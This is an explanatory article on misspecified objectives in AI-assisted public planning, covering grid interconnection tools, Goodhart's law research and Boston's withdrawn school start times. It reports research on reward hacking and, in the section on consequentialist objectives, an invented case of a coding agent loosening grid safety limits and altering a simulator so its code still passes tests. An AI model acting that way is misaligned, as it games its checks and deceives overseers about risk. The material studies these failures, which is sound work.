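# Human oversight of AI decision support in public planning when the objective is misspecified

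## AI tools in public planning and the objectives they pursue

Public planning is how governments, and the agencies and companies they regulate, decide what to build, where and under which rules. It covers power stations, transmission lines, flood defences, land for housing and national climate policy. A single plan can involve thousands of linked quantities and bind people for decades, so planners have long used computer models to compare options. More recently, they have also used language models, the systems behind chatbots, to read documents, set up calculations and draft reports.

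Most AI tools in public planning work towards an objective that someone wrote down, and it rarely includes everything the public wants. Whoever oversees the tools therefore has to check the objective as well as the calculations.

### From public purpose to adopted plan

Take an invented region whose energy agency must plan the power supply for 2035. The law asks for electricity that is affordable, reliable and clean for every resident. No computer can search for that sentence, so the agency's analysts write an **objective function**, the formula that a tool tries to make as large or as small as possible. They decide to minimise a yearly cost:

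C = B + R + V × U

B is the yearly cost of building plants and lines, and R is the cost of running them. U is the energy customers wanted but did not get, in megawatt-hours (MWh), and V is the price the analysts put on each missing MWh. The analysts also add **constraints**, which are limits that every plan must respect whatever its score. Supply plus unserved demand must equal total demand in every hour, no line may carry more than its rating, and yearly emissions must stay under a cap.

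"Clean" has become a cap, "affordable" has become B and R, and "reliable" has become U, while "every resident" is no longer included. U is a **proxy**, a measurable quantity used in place of something wanted but harder to measure.

Suppose the search narrows to two plans. Plan A costs €980 million a year to build and run and leaves 2,000 MWh unserved, nearly all of it in one mountain valley. Plan B adds a second line to the valley for €25 million a year and cuts the unserved energy to 500 MWh. With V at €10,000, Plan A scores €1,000 million and Plan B €1,010 million, so the solver (the program that does the search) returns Plan A. The solver has worked correctly, but the formula counts the missing megawatt-hours and not who goes without them. This is a **misspecified objective**, one that omits, misweights or wrongly measures part of what the planners are meant to achieve. Plan B would have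 won if the analysts had set V above roughly €16,700, so whether the valley gets its line depends on a number that few people outside the team will ever see.

Two checks apply to such a model, and people often confuse them. **Verification** means checking that the model does what its specification says. If a programmer entered V as €10, the price per kilowatt-hour, where the formula expects a price per megawatt-hour, the penalty would be a thousand times too small, and verification should catch the error. **Validation** means checking that the specification and the model fit the real problem and the public purpose. Plan A can pass verification and still fail validation if U does not capture what the law means by reliable supply for every resident.

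After the search the decision returns to people. Analysts choose which runs to show and how to describe them, and the agency's board adopts the recommendation, amends it or refuses it. **Human oversight** is a person's review of a tool's output, with the power to change or reject it. How much the board's review is worth depends on what reaches the board. A summary that gives only C and U offers no reason to doubt Plan A, while a map of unserved energy by district does. (Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output against other evidence, a habit that researchers call automation bias.)

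The legislature sets the purpose, and the analysts write the formula and pick V. The solver then finds the plan, which is the only step done by computation. The analysts present the plan, and the board adopts it.

### Four kinds of tool

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity expansion model | Hourly demand, technology and fuel costs, weather data, existing plants and lines, policy limits | Which plants, lines and storage to build, where and when, with the total cost |
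| Policy search in an integrated assessment model | A simulator that links the economy, energy, land and climate; a range of allowed policies; a score | A policy path or a rule, such as a carbon tax for each year |
| Language model that writes or runs a planning model | A request in ordinary language, grid data, access to a solver | A formulated model, solver runs, an explanation of the results |
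| Language model that drafts assessments | Applications, guidance, earlier reports | A summary, a list of defects or a draft report |

The agency in the example used a capacity expansion model. People write every equation in such a model, and a standard algorithm finds the cheapest plan that satisfies them. The model is therefore not AI in the narrow sense of software that learns its behaviour from data.

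In policy search, a program proposes a policy, runs the simulator forward (to 2100, say), records the score, adjusts the policy and repeats this many times. This is AI in the narrow sense when the search trains a neural network by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever choices led to higher scores, but not when a conventional optimiser tunes a handful of numbers. The score is often discounted welfare, the wellbeing of people over time with less weight on later years. A small change in the discount rate can then favour a different policy, as a change in V did in the example.

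Any method that searches for the best score will return Plan A if the formula ranks Plan A first, so the result for the valley is the same whether or not the method uses machine learning. Conventional optimisation therefore belongs in the same discussion as AI. It has one advantage for an overseer, since its objective is written out and anyone with access can read it.

Language models are AI in the narrow sense, and their objective is harder to identify. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) describes how they are usually trained. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, then learns from example answers, and then adjusts towards the responses that human raters preferred. None of these stages includes Kirchhoff's laws, which govern how current flows through a network, or the limits of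 a particular power line. A language model can therefore produce a fluent schedule for a set of power plants that no real grid could carry out, and a reader cannot tell that a number is wrong by looking at it.

One proposed remedy divides the work between a language model and trusted software. The language model interprets the request, picks the software and explains the result, while a trusted solver or simulator computes every number. A verification gate then tests the result against physical and operating limits before anyone sees it. If the result keeps failing, the system returns an error message instead of a figure. In a test on scheduling electric-car charging, this system matched the optimum that the solver found directly, and it cut the energy left undelivered by a factor of 7.5 to 9.5 compared with a language model working alone. In a harder test, an agent (a language model that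 calls other software in sequence to carry out a task) tried to repair 39 grid cases in which the loss of equipment pushed the network past its limits. It fixed 17, though it reduced total violations by 52.3%.

The gate is verification as defined above, and it would pass Plan A, which breaks no physical limit. This limitation matters more as language models move from running planning models to writing them. Rojas and colleagues cite earlier systems that turn a plain-language description into a ready-to-solve model of which power plants to switch on and when. In such a system, the language model translates the purpose into a formula, a task the agency's analysts did by hand, and somebody has to read the formula it wrote.

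Tools that draft assessments produce text rather than a plan or a score. Energy Central's *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting* summarises a policy memo that proposes automating environmental reviews with AI and scaling up PermitAI, a tool from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The memo is a proposal and does not show that such reviews are sound. England's tools for handling planning applications are of the same general kind.

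### Grid connection studies at PJM and Duke Energy

The clearest current uses of AI in energy planning concern connection to the grid. A developer who wants to build a power plant in the United States must request an interconnection study, which works out the plant's effect on the network, and must then agree to pay the connection cost it calculates (pv magazine USA, *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection*, 2026). According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures in T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, more than 2,000 gigawatts (GW) of generation and storage were waiting in interconnection queues at the end of 2025, and projects that began operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the process.

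PJM Interconnection runs the high-voltage grid for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. It reopened its interconnection queue under new rules in 2026 and had received 811 applications by 27 April. It uses HyperQ, a tool from the Google venture Tapestry, to help review them. According to Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, HyperQ reads applications as long as 6,000 pages in minutes, a check that normally takes weeks.

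Latitude Media describes HyperQ as software that confirms whether an application meets the requirements. PJM Interconnection, in *Over 800 New Generation Projects Seek To Connect Under PJM's Reformed Process* (2026), describes a somewhat narrower role, in which HyperQ identifies sections of documents for further review and helps to assess them. By PJM's description, the tool influences where reviewers look, but they still judge what they find. Human oversight is weakest where HyperQ flags nothing, because reviewers may not check unflagged sections for defects.

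PJM's staff then use computer models to study the remaining projects, and each developer decides whether to proceed at the resulting price. In *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, Aftab Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, ruled out autonomous operation of the grid and called the operator's discretion "more important than ever".

PJM wants to spend its time on projects that will get built, but it cannot observe that in advance, so it also relies on proxies: financial deposits and site control, meaning proof that the developer has rights to the land. HyperQ checks the proof of site control, but even a perfect check would give PJM little information about state permits or equipment supply. *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (PJM Interconnection, 2026) blames those two hurdles for slowing many of the projects that already have signed agreements,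 which total 51 GW. It also reports that 715 new applications qualified for study. PJM is evaluating HyperQ's effect during this first cycle, which it expects to complete in 2028, so claims that the tool shortens studies are still expectations.

The nonprofit RMI wants automation to go further and has recommended software that could finish the studies themselves in as little as ten days, according to pv magazine USA. Errors in the studies would be more serious than errors in document review, because the studies determine what developers pay.

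PJM cannot change its interconnection process alone. On 16 November 2026, it announced that it was filing a plan with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the national regulator of electricity transmission, to cut the projected study time from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). The regulator's power over the filing is an institutional check, meaning a duty or power held by a body outside the planning team.

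Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI more directly in its planning studies. With Amazon Web Services (AWS), it developed agents that prepare the data and launch the analyses. Physics-based simulation software that Duke's engineers already used does the calculations. Engineers direct each study and make the final decisions. T&D World reports that data preparation time has fallen from about two weeks to hours, but the figure comes from AWS, which sells the service. This division of work resembles the one that Rojas and colleagues recommend, and it has a similar weakness. If an agent loads the wrong demand forecast, the simulator will correctly compute results for the wrong case, and an engineer who looks only at those results may see no sign of the error.

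### Grid planning in the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a US government programme, launched in November 2025 and led by the Department of Energy, that applies AI to science and engineering. By October 2026 its first-year portfolio held 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In POWER Magazine's *The Genesis Mission*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, describes one of two uses on the grid as a set of agents that would help developers find and correct errors before they apply for a connection. Gil cites grid operators' estimate that 80% to 90% of applications are deficient. The grid operator PJM let 88% of its 2026 applicants through to the study stage, so if the estimate holds there, most of the defects must be ones that developers can repair.

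The other use is an emulator, a neural network that learns to imitate a slower simulator. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads work on one called GridFM, which estimates how power flows through a network. Gil's example is the Texas grid, with more than 1,000 possible connection points, 4,000 contingencies (failures of equipment that the grid should survive) and ten daily demand patterns in five-minute steps. Covering every combination takes roughly 10 billion calculations, or about 20 years by conventional methods. The team expects GridFM to need two months. A further award of $14.2 million over three years funds work towards running 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid*. At that pace, the Texas problem would take about ten days.

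GridFM departs from the rule that a trusted solver computes every number, because a learned model replaces the solver, at least in the first pass. The model's answers can be trusted only to the extent that someone has checked them against the physics on similar cases. In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, Hendrik Hamann, the Brookhaven scientist in charge, calls the model accurate and robust and reports speedups of up to 1,000-fold, which are easier to check than its accuracy or robustness.

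The official target is also ambiguous. The Department of Energy's *Scaling the Grid to Power the American Economy* sets a target of making decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improving electricity cost and reliability by "at least 10%". Control Design's *Energy department announces 26 Genesis Mission science and technology challenges* gives the improvement as "up to 10%", which makes the figure a maximum instead of a minimum. Neither version specifies how much extra cost a gain in reliability would justify, as V did in the invented region.

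Brookhaven's GridSearch system uses a grid model of this kind to prescreen thousands of connection points for those where a large new user, such as a data centre, could connect at lower cost and with less disruption. Utilities and their regulators still decide what to build, but they will mostly be choosing among the sites that pass the prescreening. They may never see a site that scores badly because of how GridSearch measures disruption.

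## How an incomplete objective leads to a bad plan

An incomplete formula often does little harm when planners compare a few ordinary plans, because a plan that does well on what the formula measures tends to do tolerably on the rest. Harm is more likely when a tool searches more widely, because some of the plans it finds score highly at the expense of what the formula leaves out.

### Four flood schemes

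Suppose a river authority has a fixed budget and three possible flood schemes, A, B and C. Its formula counts only the property damage each scheme would prevent. The authority also cares about how many households it protects, because a flooded family loses more than the repair bill. If asked, the authority's members would value that extra loss at £10,000 per household.

| Scheme | Avoided damage, the proxy (£m) | Households protected | Value of protecting them (£m) | True value (£m) |
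|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 400 | 4 | 54 |
| B | 42 | 1,500 | 15 | 57 |
| C | 30 | 1,800 | 18 | 48 |
| D | 52 | 100 | 1 | 53 |

Scheme A ranks first on avoided damage alone, but B ranks first on full value, so choosing by avoided damage loses £3m of value. Avoided damage is still a sensible proxy. It correctly ranks C last, and its correlation with full value across the three schemes is about 0.74 (on a scale from −1 to 1). An analyst who tested the proxy on these schemes might well be satisfied with it.

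The authority then pays for a wider search, which finds scheme D. D moves the flood walls from housing estates to a business park. The proxy score of the chosen plan rises from 50 to 52, but its true value falls from 54 to 53. Proxy score and true value are still positively correlated across all four schemes, at about 0.61, but the authority builds only the top-scoring scheme, and the correlation gives little information about the true value of that one scheme.

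The authority could have prevented this with even a rough weight, because B scores best at any price between about £7,300 and £40,000 per household. Leaving households out of the objective amounts to setting that price at zero, which is below that range.

### The omitted-attribute theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this result. In their model a person cares about L attributes of the world, and a machine works from a formula that mentions only J of them, where J is smaller than L. They assume the following:

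- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
- A resource limit rules out some states of the world, and every attribute uses up part of the resource.
- Each attribute has a lower bound.
- The formula rises with every attribute it mentions and ignores the others.
- The machine keeps the same formula for ever, stays within the resource limit, and gets as close as possible to the highest score.

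The first theorem is that if a machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resource on one that the objective includes and raise the score, so it could not have settled yet.

The final state may still be acceptable. The paper's second theorem gives a condition under which it is not. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person must be closed and bounded for every u.) If that holds, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimising any incomplete formula eventually takes the person's utility below any given level. The condition is often met when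 there are diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of an attribute is worth less relative to the resource it consumes.

The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The formula includes only the first two. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and cannot fall below zero, utility starts at 16. As the score rises, the site can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. Anyone who checked at that point would conclude that the formula was working. But the score there is only 10, so the search continues to roughly 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, where the score and the utility are both 14.1, and utility is lower than at the start.

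### Which assumptions hold in public planning

The solver in a capacity expansion model comes close to meeting the assumption of complete optimisation in a single run, even though this looks like the most extreme of the assumptions. The proof of the first theorem needs only a best-scoring state, so the machine does not have to run for ever.

The prediction of unlimited loss is harder to apply to public plans, which have limits. No scheme can protect fewer than zero households. In the flood example, the scheme that avoids the most damage must avoid at least the £42m that B does, so the omission can cost at most the £15m that B's households are worth. Legal minimum standards reduce the possible loss further. But the theorem does suggest that plans will end up close to those minimums. If the law requires the authority to protect at least 300 households and the formula leaves them out, a thorough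 search will tend to return a scheme that protects about 300, even though legislators meant that minimum as a last resort.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees resources for a mentioned one. This isn't always true of flood walls, because a wall around a housing estate both avoids damage and protects households. The search may therefore leave much of the omitted benefit in place. The risk is greatest where avoiding damage and protecting households compete for the same money, as they do between the estates and the business park.

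Finally, planners revise their formulas. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can turn a loss into a gain under certain conditions. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility it adds per unit of resource. If the formula contains the most sensitive attributes and the machine wastes no resources, any small enough move that raises the score also raises utility. The person can then update the formula and let the machine move again. The moves have to be small relative to the time between reviews, but a flood wall is a large move that nobody can easily undo, so revising the formula after construction helps only the next scheme. If the machine may waste resources, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, since it could trade a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score.

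Their other remedy is to hold the omitted attributes at their present level, so that any gain in score is a real gain. A river authority that had adopted A could require any replacement to protect at least 400 households. This would exclude D, but it would also leave A in place, since B scores worse on avoided damage. The rule also works only if someone has already noticed that households matter, and in that case the authority could add them to the formula. They concede that avoiding effects on a large and unknown set of attributes is difficult.

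### Three kinds of misspecification

The theorem covers attributes that are missing altogether. Formulas also go wrong in what they do contain. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted the errors into three types:

- **Misweighting**: the formula contains the right items but gives them the wrong importance. Pricing each household at £1,000 instead of £10,000 would be an example, and it would still pick D.
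- **Ontological error**: the formula uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average vehicle speed for the time people spend commuting.
- **Scope error**: the formula measures over too small an area or period. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

The categories overlap. The paper classes a COVID formula that omits political cost as ontological, though it could equally count as misweighting with a weight of zero.

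They then built nine faulty formulas across four simulators. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks on each faulty formula (the proxy reward) and measured the results on the intended one (the true reward).

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Misweighting | No | No |
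| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Too little weight on health | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
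| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the traffic case, a network controlled a few automated cars that had to join a highway full of simulated human drivers. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which briefly slowed everyone else. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many vehicles on the highway no longer had to make room. But average commute time got much worse because the people on the ramp never arrived.

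The COVID simulator used data from Austin, Texas. Each day the network received test results and could tighten, relax or maintain restrictions on a five-stage scale. When the formula omitted political cost, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. The paper classes this as a failure because imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them might provoke unrest.

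The larger network fails here only on the political term, so an official who thought early restrictions were worth their unpopularity would prefer it. The glucose simulator shows the same difficulty more clearly. Pan and colleagues treated cost to the patient as the true aim and health risk as the faulty substitute. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused the simulator with health as the true aim and a formula that favoured cheap insulin as the substitute. Neither choice is a mistake, but results of this kind depend on what the researchers count as the true aim, and in public planning people often disagree about what that aim should be.

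### The effect of stronger search

Pan and colleagues did the equivalent of widening the search in the flood example. They increased the size of their networks by a factor of between one hundred and ten thousand, depending on the simulator. Overall, larger networks earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In four of the nine cases, the true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size and behaviour changed visibly, as it did on the ramp. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A reviewer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had little warning of it.

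Factors other than size also lowered the true reward. Giving the automated cars finer control over acceleration lowered it while the proxy reward stayed about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the network better information, had a slight effect in the same direction. Reward hacking, which means scoring well on the formula at the expense of the aim, also occurred when the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. Only one of the traffic formulas had a negative correlation with the true reward.

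Pan and colleagues tried to detect the bad policies automatically by comparing each one's choices with those of a policy that people had already judged acceptable. Each detector they list scored below 60% on at least one task, using a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Those experiments used small networks and are now four years old. Later research on language models gives a more mixed picture of how capability affects the exploitation of flawed scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, reports figures from a comparison in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026). The language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a variant with further reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that training hard against a score encourages exploitation, but the comparison covers only one model family, and the review does not infer a general effect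 of model size from such rates. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a size threshold for hacking in one coding environment, similar to the earlier phase transitions. Visible hacking appeared there only in models that could also predict what the evaluator would accept.

*SpecBench* (2026) suggests the opposite. It measures how much better coding agents do on tests they can see than on hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, so only the hidden tests distinguished sound software from software fitted to the visible ones.

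The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of capability. Pan and colleagues gave a network more power to maximise one fixed formula, whereas the stronger models in SpecBench were also better at working out what the specification was meant to achieve. A conventional solver cannot work out that purpose, so a faster solver or a longer list of candidate schemes raises the score without improving understanding of the purpose, as in the earlier experiments. A language model that drafts the formula could improve at both maximising the score and understanding the purpose, but evidence from coding tasks does not show which improvement would matter more in planning.

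### When optimising a proxy still helps

Stronger search does not always hurt. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, set out when it does, using a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In one model of it, the measure is a proxy that differs from the goal by some error, and optimisation means keeping only the plans whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. A plan can pass a high threshold because it is very good or because the error inflates its score. The outcome depends on which is more common among the highest-scoring plans.

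Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the goal has four times the variance of the error. Each extra £1m of proxy then adds an average of £0.8m of real value, however high the threshold. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the surviving plans still shrinks towards zero. The paper calls this case benign. A weak correlation among top-ranked plans therefore does not prove that the search is doing harm.

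The result reverses when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are still uncommon but much more likely than under a normal distribution. In the paper's example, where large errors also tend to accompany poor plans, high scores come almost entirely from the error, and the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the threshold rises. For one setting of the tail, doubling the threshold cuts that value to a quarter. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar range, from useful to useless to harmful, as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal.

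A flood model with many small, unrelated errors in house values resembles the benign case. A model that might overvalue a single industrial site tenfold is closer to the harmful case, because a wide search will find the scheme that protects that site. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring the tails of such error distributions in real applications to future work, so a planning team would have to examine its own model.

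Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking relative to a base policy of ordinary behaviour, such as normal human driving. A proxy is a formula that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, choosing D counts as hacking only if the authority's usual practice would have produced a scheme worth more than £53m.

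They also prove a lower limit on the true gain:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Both gains are in standard deviations, r is the correlation under the base policy, and D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the situations that the base policy usually reaches. If r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5 when D is 1. When D is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement. The proof covers only situations that the base policy sometimes reaches, so it does not apply to a scheme unlike any that planners have tried.

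This suggests penalising distance from the base policy during the search. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this approach on simulators including the traffic and COVID ones. Scores nearer zero are better.

| Training | Traffic, true reward (thousands) | COVID policy, true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 |
| Proxy with the best penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 |
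| True reward itself | −0.93 | −2.65 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in both traffic and the COVID simulator. It closed about 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic, but only about 21% in the COVID simulator. A team that stays close to established practice may therefore avoid the worst plans and still miss most of the available improvement. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the type and strength of penalty that scored best on the true reward, which a planning team cannot observe.

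How distance from the base policy is measured also matters. In the COVID and glucose simulators, penalising differences in the actions chosen, instead of the situations that followed, failed to improve on the base policy. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin at each step added up to dangerous blood-sugar levels. An overseer who checks that each decision looks normal could miss a similar build-up of small changes.

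Later papers reuse these simulators. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same environments, with a COVID base policy that imitates strategies governments used, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the traffic and pandemic cases. The evidence on policy-like tasks therefore comes from a few simulators, and repeated findings from them are not independent confirmation.

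### How much a safe objective would have to specify

One remedy for an incomplete objective is to add the missing items. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information this would take when the machine is very capable. Their results concern objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the machine brought them about, as most planning objectives do.

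They compare two baselines. One is a machine that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, so it achieves little, good or bad, and roughly preserves the status quo. The other is a capable machine that pursues an unrelated goal, which they expect to be far worse. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the two, so in this model only a capable machine can cause a catastrophe.

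Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a formula must carry about the designer's true preferences to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) × K

K measures how far the threshold is from the bad baseline, and p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the easiest single outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. When p is small, any one good outcome the designer describes will probably be out of reach, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives. With a threshold of 0.5, a bad baseline of 0.01 and p at one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits.

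That is less than 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue for far larger numbers. They define an outcome as a complete record of future observations, which might take terabytes to write down, and the designer might need millions or billions of these records. The theorem is sound under its assumptions, but the conclusion that a safe formula is out of reach depends on these estimates, which Marklund and colleagues present as plausible but did not measure.

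Two of the assumptions also matter for planning. The first, made in the basic theorem, is that learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Planners rely on such inferences, since someone who values protecting 1,500 households will also value protecting 1,501. The paper extends the result to groups of similar outcomes and argues that the burden stays large, but leaves a fuller treatment to later work. The second assumption is that the designer fixes the formula before the machine learns about its environment.

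The paper gives an invented example in which a utility has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its power grid. The utility scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce shutdowns and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a major blackout grows. The utility could forbid both moves after seeing them, but the paper argues that nobody can list every such move in advance.

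A capacity expansion model could not do any of this, because it cannot change sensor limits or simulator code. Its worst plan is still a combination of plants, lines and storage that the analysts allowed. The argument applies more strongly to language-model agents that write planning models, run them and edit the surrounding code, because they can take a much wider range of actions.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Given any amount of information about the designer's preferences, some formula combined with some limited strength of optimisation will beat the status quo. The theorem does not identify the right strength. In the flood example, stopping the search at A would have been worth £1m more than carrying on to D, but nobody who looked only at avoided damage could have known when to stop.

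They suggest instead that people keep updating the formula while the machine works, by giving it feedback and answering its queries about outcomes it is unsure of. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) automates part of this by giving less weight to a score where the machine's own estimates disagree or where human raters disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds, with simulated raters in place of people. It relies on disagreement to identify a faulty score, but an omission may not produce disagreement, since every rater who assessed the avoided damage of scheme D could agree on £52m.

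## Turning a public purpose into measures, weights and limits

A few analysts usually write the objective function, but each part of it is a policy decision. They decide whose losses count and how to measure them, which limits no plan may break, how much of one aim is worth giving up for another, and how much the future matters. Making these choices in that order, before the search starts, helps because a solver does not detect omissions.

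### Who is affected: Boston's school start times

The first step is to list the people a plan could help or harm, including those who would have to rearrange their lives around it. In the invented energy region, the mountain valley would have had its own entry on this list. In 2017, Boston's school authorities learned what problems leaving people off such a list can cause.

Boston Public Schools held a competition in the winter of 2016 for a better way to build bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, the team's algorithm assigns students to stops, combines stops into routes and assigns vehicles to the routes. The district used it to cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017. The district then worked with the team on school start times, which affect routing because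 one bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times.

Superintendent Tommy Chang set out the aims in a letter printed in full in Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*. The policy was meant to correct old inequities in the timetable, start secondary schools later, release elementary pupils earlier and give priority to medically fragile students. Cost mattered too, and The Regulatory Review put the possible saving from the new routes and schedules at up to $15 million a year. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), officials said they had to move elementary classes earlier to control transport costs.

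The plan did very well on its main target. The share of students in grades 7 to 12 who started at 8:00 or later would have risen from 27% to more than 94%, the Associated Press (2017) reported. To achieve this, the district assigned new start times to 105 of its 125 schools, and WBUR (2017) reported that some elementary schools would start as early as 7:15. One parent told CBS News (*Boston Schools Cancel New Start Times After Protests*) that her school's start had moved from 9:30 to 7:15, so children in the after-school programme would spend more than 11 hours there. Parents also objected that earlier dismissal would make them pay for more childcare. The Boston NAACP, a civil rights organisation, argued that the changes would burden families of colour most, according to Metro's *Boston Public Schools will not implement new school start times*.

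Chang withdrew the times on 22 December 2017, about two weeks after the district announced them. He wrote that they had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". None of the aims in his letter measures disruption. The analysts could easily have added a rough measure, since they knew every school's old and new times. They could have capped the change at, say, one hour and shown the School Committee how many fewer high schools would start late, or how much money the cap would cost. Measuring childcare costs would have required a survey.

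Dimitris Bertsimas, who led the MIT work, later answered the objectors in K-12 Dive: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." He has a point, because dropping the plan also hurt people. The teachers' union noted that some schools would still start at 9:30 and finish after 4:10, and that many families had welcomed later high-school starts. But the parents were right about how the plan would affect their own mornings, which the stated aims did not cover. They also had no way to get the calculation redone. WBUR's *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (2017) quotes a father who called the announcement a fait accompli, and reports that the district's suggestions for coping did not include readjusting any school's schedule. The district dropped the timetable but kept the bus-routing work.

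A target that counts only routes can cause similar trouble. *AI bus route fail*, a 2023 blog post, discusses a school district that hired a company to reduce its bus routes with AI. The district went from 730 routes to 600, and press reports called the results a disaster. *AI bus route fail* points out that a cut of this size lengthens the average route by more than 15%, and some routes by much more.

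### Choosing a measure: loss-of-load expectation

Once the affected groups are on the list, each aim needs a measure. A useful test is whether the measure could stay the same while what people care about got much worse, as the standard measure of reliability in power planning could.

**Loss-of-load expectation** is the average number of days a year on which supply falls short of demand at some point. Planners simulate many years of weather and equipment failures, count the days with a shortfall and divide by the number of years. North American planners have long aimed for one such day in ten years, or 0.1 days a year. (Some countries count hours instead.)

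Take two invented power systems that each supply 20 million MWh a year and each fall short on one day in ten years.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Days short in ten years | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the shortfall | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Size of the shortfall | 100 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Energy not supplied in ten years | 200 MWh | 20,000 MWh |
| Loss-of-load expectation | 0.1 days a year | 0.1 days a year |
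| Expected unserved energy | 20 MWh a year | 2,000 MWh a year |

P cuts power to a few neighbourhoods for an evening. Q leaves perhaps a quarter of its customers without power for most of a winter day, when people can die of cold. A planner who sees only the expected number of shortfall days cannot tell them apart, and a solver that must meet a limit of 0.1 days will choose Q if it is a euro cheaper. Counting hours instead of days would show that Q's shortfall lasts ten times as long, but not how much demand goes unmet.

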